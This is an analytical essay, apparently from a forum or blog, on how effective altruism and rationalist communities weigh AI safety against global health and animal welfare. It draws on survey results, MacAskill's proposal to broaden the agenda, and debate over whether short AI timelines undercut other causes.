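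The Centre still has to decide who speaks at its conferences. In 2023 a third of the main-stage content at its EA Global conferences covered issues common to all causes. Of the rest, 64% was about existential risk (about 43% of all main-stage content), 21% about global health and 15% about animals. Robinson expected AI safety to keep getting more attention than any other cause.

He acknowledged how such choices can go wrong. The Centre gives some weight to the views of experienced people, including those who attend an invitation-only forum for the movement's leaders. If these attendees favour work on existential risk, the organisers have a reason to invite more people who do that work, and the next survey of attendees will show even more support for it. He also rejected the alternative of following the membership's views, because he sees the community as the Centre's team rather than its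 customers.

Funders also influence which causes the movement favours. The Centre devoted a 2024 conference near San Francisco to global catastrophic risks, partly because of its funder's priorities. A commenter pointed out that existential risk did not become more important when Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, started funding it, or less important when he was exposed as a fraud. The commenter suggested that funders should not judge general community builders by which causes their members choose. That seems a fair test of whether an organisation puts principles first, and the Centre has not always passed it. A former manager of its grants to local groups later regretted judging the groups largely by whether members got jobs that looked impactful, which gave organisers a reason to steer people towards careers the Centre would recognise.

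In *Stewardship*, Robinson and Howie (2025) confirmed that the Centre would not become an AI organisation, and made growth its main goal for 2025 and 2026. The number of people using its programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025, against a target of 7.5–10%, according to its progress report, *Building sustainable momentum* (2026). This is good evidence that the movement is not dying out, but it does not show that its members are choosing causes well. The departing head of the Centre's online team wrote in *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026) that growth makes sense if the work of figuring out how to do the most good is healthy, but was not convinced that it was. The departing head also predicted that the Centre's strategy would start to cover this work from 2027.

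### MacAskill's proposal

MacAskill also supports putting principles first, but he worries that people use the phrase as an excuse to keep the causes they already had. Like Schubert, he thinks a neutral movement can concentrate on one cause. He gives the example of Y Combinator, a start-up investor that looks for whichever companies will make the most money. Recently, about 90% of the companies it backed worked on AI. But he thinks it would be a mistake for every effective altruist to focus on AI.

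His own proposal is to add problems that AI safety usually leaves out:

- how AI systems should behave, which he calls AI character, and whether they should simply follow instructions or have values of their own;
- the welfare of AI systems, and what economic and political rights they should have;
- coups by people who control powerful AI, the preservation of democracy, and the gradual loss of human influence without any coup;
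- AI that persuades people or damages their ability to tell what is true, and AI that helps them reason and cooperate;
- the governance of space, the risk of suffering on an enormous scale, and research on which of these problems should come first.

Under MacAskill's proposal, global health, factory farming, AI safety and the prevention of engineered pandemics would all stay. He suggested that about 15% of effective altruists should work mainly on the new problems for now, rising to 30% or more. He also suggested that these problems should take up at least 30% of introductory courses, and that the transition to a society with AGI should make up about half of the movement's public debate online.

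He believes that the added problems together matter at least as much as keeping AI under control and preventing engineered pandemics, and that far fewer people work on them. Technical AI safety has several training fellowships, and he estimates that starting salaries at some companies can reach about $1 million a year, including shares. People who campaign publicly about AI earn much less and get more abuse. He also thought the movement lacked intellectual direction, with its best thinkers writing elsewhere, and hoped that hard, unanswered questions would bring them back.

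MacAskill concedes that his main arguments will look weak to anyone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely, as many rationalists do. How likely a takeover must be to weaken his arguments depends on how neglected the other problems are. In an example with invented numbers, 3,000 people work on preventing a takeover and 30 on preventing coups by people who control AI. A coup would be as bad as a takeover and has a 5% chance of happening if AI doesn't take over first. Doubling the effort on either risk would reduce it by the same proportion.

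| Chance of an AI takeover | Overall chance of a coup | Where one more person does more good |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5% | Coups, by a factor of 5 |
| 83% | 0.8% | About equal |
| 90% | 0.5% | Takeover, by a factor of 1.8 |

On these assumptions, even someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 75% should send the next person to work on coups. This may be why MacAskill found that people much more worried about takeover than he is often agreed with him. The advantage would shrink as more people moved, and it depends on the thirty-first person having useful work to do. MacAskill's biggest reservation is that these fields have few organisations to join, much as AI takeover risk did around 2014. He expects most people to do something else until the fields are ready.

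One commenter thought the movement was healthier than MacAskill suggested and didn't need constant intellectual breakthroughs. The commenter said that its charities were growing, campaigns against factory farming were winning, and people who had spent years building a career in one cause shouldn't be hurried into the next. MacAskill answered that effective altruism is about doing the most good, rather than a lot of good. He expects more change in the next two decades than in the last two centuries, and would be surprised if priorities chosen before that change were still right after it. That is a good reason to look for new priorities, but a weaker reason for an experienced malaria researcher to leave the field, since the researcher would lose years of expertise and might not be good at designing rules for space.

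MacAskill works on this agenda at Forethought, which he co-founded. According to its launch announcement, *Forethought*, the team started in mid-2024 and grew out of the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, which had supported academic work on how to do the most good with limited resources. It now studies how to navigate the transition to superintelligent AI. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) lists plans to work with AI companies on safeguards against power grabs, to study whether deals with AI systems could make a takeover less likely, and to explore space governance. The top item in its 2026 list, *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, is an independent organisation to test the character of AI models. Forethought credits its research with shaping 80,000 Hours' list of top problems, so MacAskill's proposal has already had some effect.

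### The argument in 2026

Reardon published a more hopeful essay in March 2026, along with a plan to revive local communities. He thinks the collapse of FTX sped up two existing trends, the move towards conventional professional organisations and the growing agreement that AI outweighs other causes. The people he most admires in AI safety started by wanting to do good and comparing ways to do it, and they "believe in the tools more than the conclusions" (Reardon). If AI stopped being a threat, he expects they would start reading about animal welfare the next day.

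One commenter doubted that a movement could hold together if its members valued its tools most and also treated the priority of AI safety as settled. The commenter cited Forethought as an example of the narrowing. The old Forethought foundation had funded dozens of doctoral students from various fields and brought them together in Oxford for a month, while most of the new organisation's research seems to come from its own staff. The commenter agreed that AI was the most important issue but had spent years building a career in something else, partly on the movement's advice. For people in that position, the commenter said, a global health conference was becoming more useful than an effective altruism one.

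The same commenter wrote that funding for other causes had dried up. Others disputed this with figures on GiveWell and animal charities, and noted that a general job board had listed 148 vacancies in four days, only ten of them classed as AI safety. The commenter conceded the point about large organisations but said that individuals had far fewer fellowships and small grants to apply for than five years earlier. Both sides may be right, because a funder can give more to large charities without offering more grants to individuals.

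Another reader pointed out that about half of the potential audience thinks AI is clearly the biggest thing happening and the other half thinks it is overhyped, so it's hard to run a course that suits both. Reardon answered that effective altruism should be where people first form their view of AI. That works for an introductory course, but it is less help to an organiser planning later meetings, when half the group wants to discuss AI policy and the rest have stopped attending.

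### Was global poverty a lure?

Critics outside the movement suspect that its leaders cared about AI all along. Their suspicion has reached a wider audience since the Trump administration began attacking effective altruists over AI regulation, as Nolan and Forlini (2026) describe in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt made this charge most fully in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*. Drawing on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, she argued that the founders planned from the start to attract people with the cause of global poverty and then convert them to AI risk.

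Her evidence includes two comments that MacAskill posted in 2012, under his earlier surname, Crouch. In June he wrote that new effective altruists tend to start with poverty or animals and are often convinced by the arguments about existential risk once they hear them. In November he wrote that, for anyone who takes those arguments seriously, "alleviating global poverty is dwarfed by existential risk mitigation". He also wrote that saving a life in a poor country was still good.

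These comments show that MacAskill took existential risk very seriously by 2012 and had noticed that newcomers often changed their minds, but not that there was a plan to deceive anyone. People who compare causes impartially may well come to favour one they didn't expect to, and MacAskill made both comments on public forums.

Other quotations that Weiss-Blatt collected are more damaging. In 2011 a pseudonymous user, whom she identifies as an influential figure in Giving What We Can, discussed the careers group that became 80,000 Hours. The user said it was right to talk about "lives saved" in public, let committed members hear about existential risk, and direct resources to it if a good opportunity came up. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that the rest of effective altruism mattered to him only insofar as it eventually got people involved in "the actual plot". In 2015 both he and Scott Alexander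 thought existential risk should not be the movement's public face. But Alexander did not hide his own views, as he published a defence of AI risk charities that same year.

The claim that poverty was planned from the start as a lure for AI is also hard to reconcile with the movement's history. GiveWell recommended poverty charities years before the Centre for Effective Altruism existed, and GiveWell's co-founder, Karnofsky, publicly doubted that MIRI was a good place to give. He can't have been promoting malaria nets to draw people to a cause he did not yet support. 80,000 Hours has openly ranked AI first since 2016. And if poverty had been only a lure, the movement's largest funder would have little reason to make its biggest commitments to malaria in 2026, long after AI became the movement's most prominent cause.

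Robinson told AFP in November that global health has received "much more money than AI" for many years, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). In 2024 GiveWell raised $310 million from donors other than Open Philanthropy, nearly twice what Open Philanthropy committed to AI safety that year. The gap has since narrowed. By 2025 Open Philanthropy's AI safety commitments were close to its grants for people and farm animals combined, so Robinson's "much more" is less accurate now. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026), Abi Olvera, a member of the movement, cites GiveWell's estimate of about 340,000 lives saved.

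Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) makes the related accusation that the money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. This is more plausible for AI safety grants, which pay researchers, many of them from the movement, than for a $212 million grant for mosquito nets. The charge could be true of a growing part of the spending but not all of it.

The remaining complaint is about candour, and effective altruists made it themselves. Weiss-Blatt quotes Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016 after reading material mostly about poverty and then found at a conference in Oxford that the core members mostly favoured the far future. He agreed with them, but the contrast reminded him a little of a conspiracy or a church. A community builder wrote in 2020 that their 80,000 Hours adviser seemed to have a hidden agenda to push them towards AI. By 2019, a guide for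 organisers already warned against this and recommended that they mention a wide range of causes.

Listing AI among other causes doesn't tell newcomers that many leaders of effective altruism put it first. Robinson's 2024 post said so and gave figures. But a year later MacAskill still had the impression that the movement's communications staff wanted to play down its focus on AI. He thought this was a mistake because AI is important and because effective altruists deserve credit for having noticed it early. Playing down the focus on AI also gives critics like Weiss-Blatt a reason to keep asking what the movement isn't telling newcomers.

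## What surveys show about priorities in the two communities

Many of effective altruism's leaders put AI first, but its members are more evenly divided. In the 2024 survey of the movement, the latest with published results, AI risk and global health nearly tied for first. It is harder to check whether rationalists care only about AI, because the LessWrong census has no question comparing causes. Answers to its other questions suggest that many LessWrong readers don't fit that description.

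### How effective altruists rate causes

Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that about 1,850 people rated causes in the 2024 survey. They used a five-point scale, and Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey* gives its full wording for 2022. A 1 means the cause should get no resources, a 2 that it should get some but is not a priority, a 3 that it deserves significant resources but less than the top priorities, a 4 that it is a near-top priority, and a 5 that it is the top priority. Respondents can give several causes a 5.

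| Cause (2024) | Top priority | Near-top priority | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 35% | about 35% | about 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | about 40% | about 70% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 47% | 62% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | about 34% | about 55% |
| Mental health | 5% | 14% | 19% |

AI risk and global health both averaged just under 4. More respondents gave a 5 to animal welfare than to biosecurity, but more also gave it a 3 or below, so its average was lower. Opinion on climate change was split, with 35% rating it 4 or 5 and 38% rating it 1 or 2. For each cause on the list, at least half of the respondents thought it deserved significant resources.

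In 2015 global health was far ahead. Ratings for AI risk and animal welfare have risen steadily since the survey first included them, while most other causes peaked around 2020 and have since fallen. Some of this came from people changing their minds. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* reports that 42% of respondents had switched causes since joining. Of those, 57% had left global poverty and 54% had moved to the long-term future and catastrophic risks, so each group was nearly a quarter of all respondents. Effective altruists do switch causes, then, as cause neutrality requires. But most switched in the same direction, and the survey can't show whether they were following the evidence or the movement's leaders.

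Turnover among respondents also explains some of the trend. The share of respondents who called themselves highly engaged grew from 44% in 2019 to 55% in 2022, and highly engaged people rate AI risk higher, so the average would have risen even if nobody had changed their mind. Turnover can't explain all of the trend, because Elsey and Moss found that AI risk ratings rose among both more and less engaged respondents. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of people rating causes fell from about 3,000 to about 1,850, and those who stopped answering may have had different priorities from those who stayed.

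### The divide over engagement

Self-reported engagement predicts people's priorities better than age, gender or anything else the researchers tested. In 2022, 47% of highly engaged respondents gave their highest rating only to long-term causes such as AI risk and biosecurity, while 13% gave it only to near-term ones such as global poverty. Among less engaged respondents, 26% gave it only to long-term causes and 31% only to near-term ones.

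One reader objected that the movement tends to measure engagement by whether people work in it, so someone who works elsewhere and gives much of their salary to malaria charities may look less engaged than an AI safety researcher who is no more committed. Moss agreed that engagement is not the same as commitment or impact, but replied that people who have taken the Giving What We Can pledge also favour long-term causes more than other respondents do. This is a good reply because the pledge is a commitment to give and doesn't depend on where someone works.

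Another reader pointed out that most movement-building money goes to groups that favour long-term causes, and was not surprised that those causes have many supporters. Moss doubted that dividing support by funding could correct for this. He suspected that much of the influence comes from the views of respected effective altruists, which are partly separate from what funders pay for.

Views about how to reason about doing good also predict priorities. In 2022, 66% of respondents were comfortable supporting work with a low probability of a high impact, but only 37% endorsed being roughly neutral about risk, and 41% rejected it. Forty-six percent agreed that the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, and 37% disagreed. People who agreed with these statements tended to rate AI risk higher and global poverty lower. Ratings of biosecurity and nuclear security varied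 much less with these answers. This fits Karnofsky's view that people with different worldviews disagree about how to reason as well as about the facts. The answers also mean that many effective altruists don't accept the plain expected-value reasoning that makes the strongest case for a single cause.

### Ranking AI first and funding only AI

A rating of 5 for AI risk says little about how much money should be left for anything else. A supplementary survey in the winter of 2023–24 asked about this directly, and roughly 600 people took part. On average they gave these shares of the movement's resources to each cause:

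| Cause | Average share |
|---|---|
| Global health and development | 29.7% |
| AI risk | 23.2% |
| Farm animal welfare | 18.7% |
| Other existential risks | 16.0% |
| Wild animal welfare | 5.1% |
| Other causes | 7.3% |

The average of 23% for AI mostly reflects people who would divide resources among several causes, rather than a quarter of people giving it everything. Elsey and Moss estimated that 37% of respondents would give AI risk their largest share, or tie it for largest, but that for each cause other than wild animals, no more than about 10% would give nothing. Someone who thought only AI deserved resources would give global health nothing, so at most about a tenth of respondents can have held that view.

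The question was about the movement's resources, though, not the respondent's own. The engineer with $10,000 could give every dollar to AI safety and still want the movement to spend 30% on global health, because only the movement's budget is large enough to run into diminishing returns. An effective altruist who works only on AI may therefore sincerely want a broad movement.

In 2024 the researchers used broader categories. Ballan reports that respondents gave 35.0% to long-term causes, 36.6% to near-term causes that help people, 24.3% to near-term causes that help animals and 10.0% to other causes. These add up to 106% because each average covers only the people who filled in that category. Highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% to long-term causes and 29.6% to near-term causes that help people, while less engaged respondents gave 29.7% and 45.8%.

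Respondents to the supplementary survey would allocate 39% to AI and other existential risks, which is close to the share of its 2025 spending that Coefficient Giving put into AI and biosecurity (about 40%). They would allocate 23.8% to farm and wild animals, slightly more than to AI alone and much more than the movement had been spending on animals.

The supplementary survey also tested whether shared principles hold the movement together, as Robinson hopes. Most respondents said that effective altruism's ideas had mattered more than its causes in getting them involved. But when asked whether they would have joined a movement that did little about the causes they then cared about most, 57% thought it at least probable and 32% thought they probably wouldn't have. A movement that dropped everything but AI could lose many people who sincerely say they came for the principles.

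### What leaders want

Leaders who met in 2019 wanted a larger share for AI and other existential risks than respondents to the supplementary survey did, and a smaller share for global health and farm animals. A reader of the results said that the organisers had historically not invited people who promoted global health, which, if true, partly explains the leaders' answers.

The same problem affects a 2026 poll on how to divide effort among existential risks, taken by 59 people at a meeting on the subject. Malaria and farm animals were not options. Forty-three respondents wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, respondents wanted slightly less work on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, though those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more. A critic objected that the organisers had invited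 people partly for their views and given them widely read memos recommending work on human power grabs, so their agreement with the memos proved little. An organiser replied that many guests had thought about the question beforehand and that guests had voted those memos up the reading list. Either way, people who prioritise existential risk disagree about how widely to spread their effort.

### What LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten readers report

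LessWrong's *Surveys*, the site's index of polls, lists a 2025 census but no results for it, so the latest available results are from 2024. That census had 279 respondents, down from 3,083 in 2016. They estimated the probability of a global catastrophe, but not of one caused by AI, and reported how much they had given to charity, but not to which causes. The median respondent had given $300 in the past year, while a few large donors raised the average to $7,085.

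The most useful question asked people which communities they considered themselves members of. Scott Alexander asks similar questions in the survey for his blog Astral Codex Ten, which has many rationalist readers. *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports 5,975 participants, but the findings Alexander highlighted concern subjects such as crime, architecture and long COVID rather than causes.

| Survey and identity | Yes | Sort of | No |
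|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong 2024: effective altruism | 26% | 31% | 43% |
| LessWrong 2024: AI alignment | 24% | 29% | 47% |
| Astral Codex Ten 2025: effective altruist | 12% | 33% | 55% |
| Astral Codex Ten 2025: LessWronger or rationalist | 13% | 44% | 44% |

Nearly half of the LessWrong respondents did not consider themselves part of the AI alignment community even loosely, and slightly more respondents identified with effective altruism than with AI alignment. Only 15% gave AI as their field of work or study. These results weaken the view that rationalists focus single-mindedly on AI risk, but they don't refute it. A programmer who thinks AI outweighs every other cause but does nothing about it would answer "no" to the alignment question.

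### Who answers

None of these surveys used a random sample. The LessWrong figure of 26% would be accurate to within about five percentage points if respondents had been chosen at random, but they chose to take part. Of those who answered, 41% had read all or nearly all of Yudkowsky's main series of essays, and 27% had written a post that reached the front page. The organiser refused to believe that 27% of all LessWrong users had done so. People who come to the site only for AI research may also skip a community census. The organiser, who ignores most of the AI posts, guessed that other users read nothing else. The census could therefore understate how many LessWrong users put AI first.

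The Effective Altruism Survey reaches more highly engaged people than casual ones. In 2022, about 29% of respondents reached the survey through the EA Forum and 21% through 80,000 Hours, but fewer than 1% through LessWrong. The 2024 averages imply that a little under 60% of respondents were highly engaged. If only 25% of the movement were highly engaged, long-term causes would get 32% of resources instead of 35%, and near-term help for people 42% instead of 37%. Global health would move clearly ahead, but no cause would receive close to all of the resources.

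Recruiting a sample differently can change the order of priorities. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that effective altruists active in more than ten causes generally found AI risk less promising than global health or animal welfare. A commenter in the discussion found this surprising, because animal welfare was well behind the other two causes in the larger survey at the time. The commenter also warned against taking the near-tie between AI and global poverty as a sign that effective altruists are lukewarm about the long term, because it came from averaging two groups with different priorities.

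Such surveys are better at showing that a view exists, and which other views tend to accompany it, than at measuring how common it is. The link between engagement and support for prioritizing AI risk has appeared repeatedly since 2019, so it is probably real. A five-point difference between AI risk and global health in a single year could easily result from who happened to respond.

### How far apart the communities are

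The overlap is large among LessWrong's respondents, 57% of whom identify at least partly with effective altruism. The overlap is harder to work out for Astral Codex Ten, where 56% of readers identify at least partly as rationalists and 45% at least partly as effective altruists. Based on those totals alone, anywhere from 2% to 45% of readers could be both.

Surveys of effective altruists suggest that the movement's ties to LessWrong have loosened. In a 2014 survey, 255 of 813 effective altruists had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, though the survey probably overrepresented the site's users. *EA Survey 2022* found that LessWrong and Alexander's blogs had been less important in getting recent recruits involved than earlier ones. Rethink Priorities found that 72% of respondents to the 2019 survey belonged to at least one of five groups, including LessWrong, local groups and the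 EA Forum, but that far fewer were involved in several.

The two communities' surveys don't share a question about causes, so no comparable figure exists for the difference in their priorities. Nothing in the LessWrong census suggests that readers typically think only AI deserves resources. That view would put them at least 60 percentage points away from highly engaged effective altruists, who give all long-term causes together 39%. A gap that large would be surprising, because more than half of LessWrong respondents identify at least partly with effective altruism. Within effective altruism, highly engaged and less engaged respondents differ by 16 points over how much to spend on people in the near term. Adding the same allocation question to the next LessWrong census would show whether rationalists differ from effective altruists by more than 16 points.

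## Do short AI timelines make other causes pointless?

As the expected arrival of transformative AI has moved closer, more effective altruists have come to think that AI takes away the reason to work on other causes. They think it will soon wipe out whatever a programme achieves, deliver the same result anyway, or change the world so much that the programme no longer makes sense. This view is stronger than giving AI risk the top rating in a survey, since someone can do that and still think that malaria nets do as much good as ever.

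Hayley Clatterbuck and other researchers at Rethink Priorities examined this view in 2025. They had often heard it at a conference in the San Francisco Bay Area from people who had begun to doubt their own projects, and some potential funders had told them much the same. They concluded that AI threatens the value of some projects but not others, so the argument doesn't justify dismissing a whole cause.

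### Outweighing and undercutting

AI outweighs a cause if work on AI does more good per dollar, and AI undercuts a cause if it reduces the good that the cause can do. In the earlier $12.50 example, AI safety work outweighs nets by a factor of 400, but nets still save just as many lives. If AI also halved the good that nets do, saving a life with them would cost $10,000 instead of $5,000, and the factor would be 800. A donor who trusts the $12.50 figure would choose AI safety over nets with or without the undercutting.

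A reader on the EA Forum made a similar objection to the researchers, writing that the main reason to put AI first is that AI is a big deal, and that showing other work keeps its value doesn't rebut this. The researchers had left out the larger comparison between AI and other causes because it was too big for one project. The reader was right that this comparison matters more. But undercutting still matters to anyone who will keep funding other causes, because it affects which malaria, animal or poverty projects they should choose.

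Another reader worried that people would ask whether AI makes their current work useless, decide that it doesn't, and carry on without asking whether they could do far more good elsewhere. The researchers accepted that their approach carried this risk.

### What happens to a 30-year programme

Suppose a programme yields one unit of good a year for 30 years, and there is a 60% chance that AI will make everything after year five worthless or redundant. Its expected value falls from 30 units to 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 5 = 15. A programme that was three times as good as the next best option would still be better after losing half its value, even if the other option lost nothing.

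How much a programme loses depends on when its benefits arrive. These three are equally good if AI never interferes:

| Programme | Value without AI | Value with a 60% chance that AI cancels everything after year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units a year for 3 years | 30 | 30 |
| 1 unit a year for 30 years | 30 | 15 |
| Nothing for 10 years, then 1.5 units a year for 20 years | 30 | 12 |

The fast programme is now two and a half times as good as the slow one. Mosquito nets resemble the fast programme because they last about three years. AI would have to end malaria or humanity within that time to make this year's nets pointless. The comparison isn't exact, because the children the nets save would normally live for decades afterwards.

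One reader suggested a more moderate claim, that AI reduces the expected value of other causes by perhaps 50–90%, which would still have large consequences for a big funder. On Karnofsky's rough curve, if other causes are unaffected, a cause whose opportunities become half as good should get about 37% of its former budget, and one whose opportunities keep only 30% of their value should get about 18%.

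Clatterbuck replied that applying the same discount to every project is no better than dismissing them all, because AI can also make a project more valuable. For example, restricting the sale of ingredients for biological weapons does only moderate good while most would-be attackers don't know how to make them. If AI gives them that knowledge, the restrictions become much more important.

### If AI causes a catastrophe

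If AI kills everyone in 2035, slow research and institution-building lose the most value. A vaccine that would have been ready in 2042 helps nobody, and neither does a health ministry reform that would have taken until then to work. Benefits that arrive before 2035 still count, such as sparing a hen a year in a cage in 2027.

The loss to later work is proportional to the chance of catastrophe. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated a 1 in 10 chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century and a 1 in 1,000 chance that nuclear weapons would, though he has since adjusted both estimates slightly. If we treat all such catastrophes as extinction, nuclear risk reduces the expected value of work on other causes by at most 0.1%, and AI risk reduces it by at most 10%, which still leaves most of the value. For someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, the reduction is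 up to half.

In *Do short AI timelines demand short giving timelines?*, a discussion on the EA Forum, a donor who had signed the Giving What We Can pledge reasoned that if superintelligence goes horribly, nobody will be around to help in 2040, and if it goes wonderfully, nobody will need help that badly. Both outcomes favoured giving to global health soon. Another participant suggested that someone who puts the chance of extinction above 99% could fund alignment research or a moratorium on AI, or else "accept death and donate to near-term global welfare charities". The charities look fairly good in that case, since there is almost no long-term future to weigh against them. Extreme pessimism is therefore a reason to work exclusively on AI only if that work has some chance of succeeding, and otherwise it is a reason to help people and animals quickly.

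Some AI catastrophes would leave people alive. AI could entrench a dictatorship or lead to factory farming on a much larger scale, and earlier work on democracy or animal welfare might make those outcomes less likely. Such work could then be worth more than it would be without AI.

### If AI brings abundance

In the optimistic version of the argument, an aligned superintelligence will eradicate malaria and make factory farming unnecessary, so today's charities only achieve sooner what would happen anyway. Even then, preventing malaria deaths for five years is a large benefit. The argument is much stronger against programmes that raise incomes slowly. The EA Forum post *Should recent ai progress change the plans of people* argues that people who expect AI to go well should expect extremely fast growth and be much less excited about deworming. Deworming is partly meant to help children earn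 more as adults, which would hardly matter if AI had already made everyone rich.

Research that AI could do faster is also at risk, but not all research is. The Rethink Priorities team gave the example of a report on how many farmed chickens have sores on their feet. Cameras or sensors in the barn floor could eventually collect the data, but sending a person may be cheaper for some time.

The researchers suggested checking what a project needs in order to succeed. It may need new inventions, money, changes in the law or public acceptance, and AI's ability to supply inventions is the least doubtful. HIV treatment shows how much the others matter. The drugs are extraordinarily good, but political changes in the United States have removed much of the money and infrastructure for delivering them. A project's prospects also depend on whether anyone will use AI to resist it. No industry defends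 malaria, whereas meat companies can use AI to make factory farms more profitable.

One reader thought the researchers were underestimating how fast technology could end factory farming. AI might design a much cheaper way to make meat without animals, and investors could then build many production plants at once, perhaps within a couple of years. The researchers agreed that building the plants was unlikely to be the main obstacle, but they expected consumer resistance and legal barriers. If they are right, work on attitudes and legislation keeps more of its value than research into cheaper production.

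It is also inconsistent to rely on future AI only for other causes. If AI will soon do malaria research better than people can, it may also do alignment research better, as Christiano hopes. Today's alignment research can still be useful, because alignment may have to come before abundance, but AI safety projects then need the same scrutiny as malaria projects.

### Why a child saved from malaria may gain more

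Saving a life is different from raising an income, because only people who are alive then can benefit from future abundance. Nardo illustrates this on the EA Forum with a model whose numbers Nardo says are completely made up. In the model, an ordinary life lasts 80 years and contains one unit of welfare a year. If superintelligent AI arrives in 50 years, people live to 1,000 and enjoy 1,000 units a year from then on.

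The model measures how well a life goes by the logarithm of its total welfare, so doubling the welfare of a short, poor life counts as much as doubling that of a long, rich one. Without AI, a bed net that saves a five-year-old raises the child's lifetime welfare from 5 units to 80, a gain of ln(80/5) = 2.8. With AI, the child lives 50 more ordinary years and then 945 extraordinary ones. This raises lifetime welfare to about 945,000 units, a gain of 12.1, which is more than four times as large.

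AI-driven abundance makes saving a life more valuable, but it makes small welfare gains almost worthless. Suppose a donor instead gives ten extra units of welfare to a child who would have survived anyway. Without AI, the gain is ln(90/80), or about 0.12. With AI, adding ten units to 945,000 gives a gain of about 0.00001.

The result for life-saving holds even if AI will probably kill everyone. Suppose AI arrives in ten years and either kills everyone or brings the abundance in the model. If it kills everyone, the child gains only ten years, worth 1.1 on the same scale. If it brings abundance, the gain is 12.2. Saving the child is worth more than it would be without AI as long as the chance of abundance is at least about 15%.

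These figures depend on the poor sharing in the abundance, and a commenter on *The costs of caution*, another EA Forum post, doubted that they would. Existing wealth fails to reach the poorest people, and the commenter saw no reason why AGI would not be used for bigger houses, space travel and slightly longer lives for the rich. Coey (2026) considers whether AI could move radical life extension from "too hard" to "achievable at considerable expense", in which case societies might spend a much larger share of their income on health. If the treatments stayed expensive, a child in the Democratic Republic of the Congo would probably be among the last to get them. A much smaller improvement would still help. If the child lived to 100 with no rise in yearly welfare, the gain would be 3.0 instead of 2.8.

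The model also includes only effects on the child. If a future society divides a fixed amount of wealth among everyone alive, one more person leaves slightly less for each of the others. Donors who care about total welfare would have to subtract that loss, while those who care about the child now at risk would give it little weight.

### If AI makes present plans obsolete

AI might radically change laws, prices and political alliances without bringing either catastrophe or utopia. Some people conclude that it is better to save money, keep options open and make new plans once conditions are stable again. This argument counts most against work that relies on today's institutions, such as a ten-year campaign aimed at a particular regulator. A study of how to build clinics in a poor country might be useless if these changes come next year but very useful if they come in 20 years.

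Some knowledge will still be useful after the change. AI may reorganise the poultry industry and so change which companies are worth campaigning against, but it is less likely to change whether chickens can suffer or what makes them suffer. Waiting would also lose staff to other jobs, and a movement that paused for five years could have few experienced people left when it needed them.

The researchers also argued that if a donor has no idea whether AI will help or hurt a project, the two possibilities may cancel out and leave the original plan as the best guess. This reasoning holds only if the possibilities are roughly balanced. They aren't for a slow drug-discovery project, because AI could easily make it redundant and is much less likely to make it more valuable.

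A better argument for waiting to donate is that AI might replace most human labour. A participant in the discussion of giving timelines pointed out that people's wealth might then depend mainly on what they owned beforehand. Poor people would still need help, and a donor who had saved could give more.

Uncertainty about the future affects AI work too, since today's safety techniques and policy proposals may not suit later AI systems and governments. Short timelines make AI work more urgent, but they don't necessarily make each dollar do more good. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* describes a scenario in which AI research is automated soon. In that scenario, the AI safety community would be fairly rich from its investments in AI companies, but probably couldn't spend most of the money effectively in time. It would also have little time to use AGI for safety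 work before superintelligence arrived.

People who accept that everything depends on how AI turns out may still have reasons to work on other things. Systems for detecting new pathogens, and the international agreements behind them, might help in an AI crisis. Animal advocates might influence what future AI systems value, partly by changing what those systems learn from. The researchers did not try to show that these were the best ways to make AI go well. But if animal advocacy counts as AI work because it affects AI's values, the claim that only AI work matters is no longer a reason to stop advocating for animals.

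### When AI might arrive, and how fast the rest would follow

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" to mean an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He saw a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, with full AGI three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human thought, including developing new scientific theories.

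Demis Hassabis, another founder of DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years (around 2028 or 2029). Earlier in 2026 he had said three to five years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). His definition of AGI requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, so it is closer to Legg's full version, which Legg expected in the early 2030s.

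The leaders of AI companies have a good recent forecasting record, although they have an interest in sounding confident. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, the public and AI experts had mostly expected too little. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and the progress they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. If the same pattern held for longer forecasts, which is far from certain, Hassabis's two to three years could mean two to nine.

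An AI system that can do a researcher's job will not immediately transform hospitals and farms. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects on society more than its capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

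Kapoor and colleagues give medicine as one example. AI may discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to check that the drugs are safe. Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether testing could be made faster, and how regulators would have to change. They think reforming institutions is one of the most useful things to do before AI spreads, although it is the kind of slow work that short timelines seem to rule out.

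They also question how soon AI will be able to speed up its own development without people. AI has improved rapidly at tasks where success is easy to check, but they see a "growing chasm" between these and open-ended tasks. When they first tested whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models. Todd's comparison is a good reason not to assume the gap will last.

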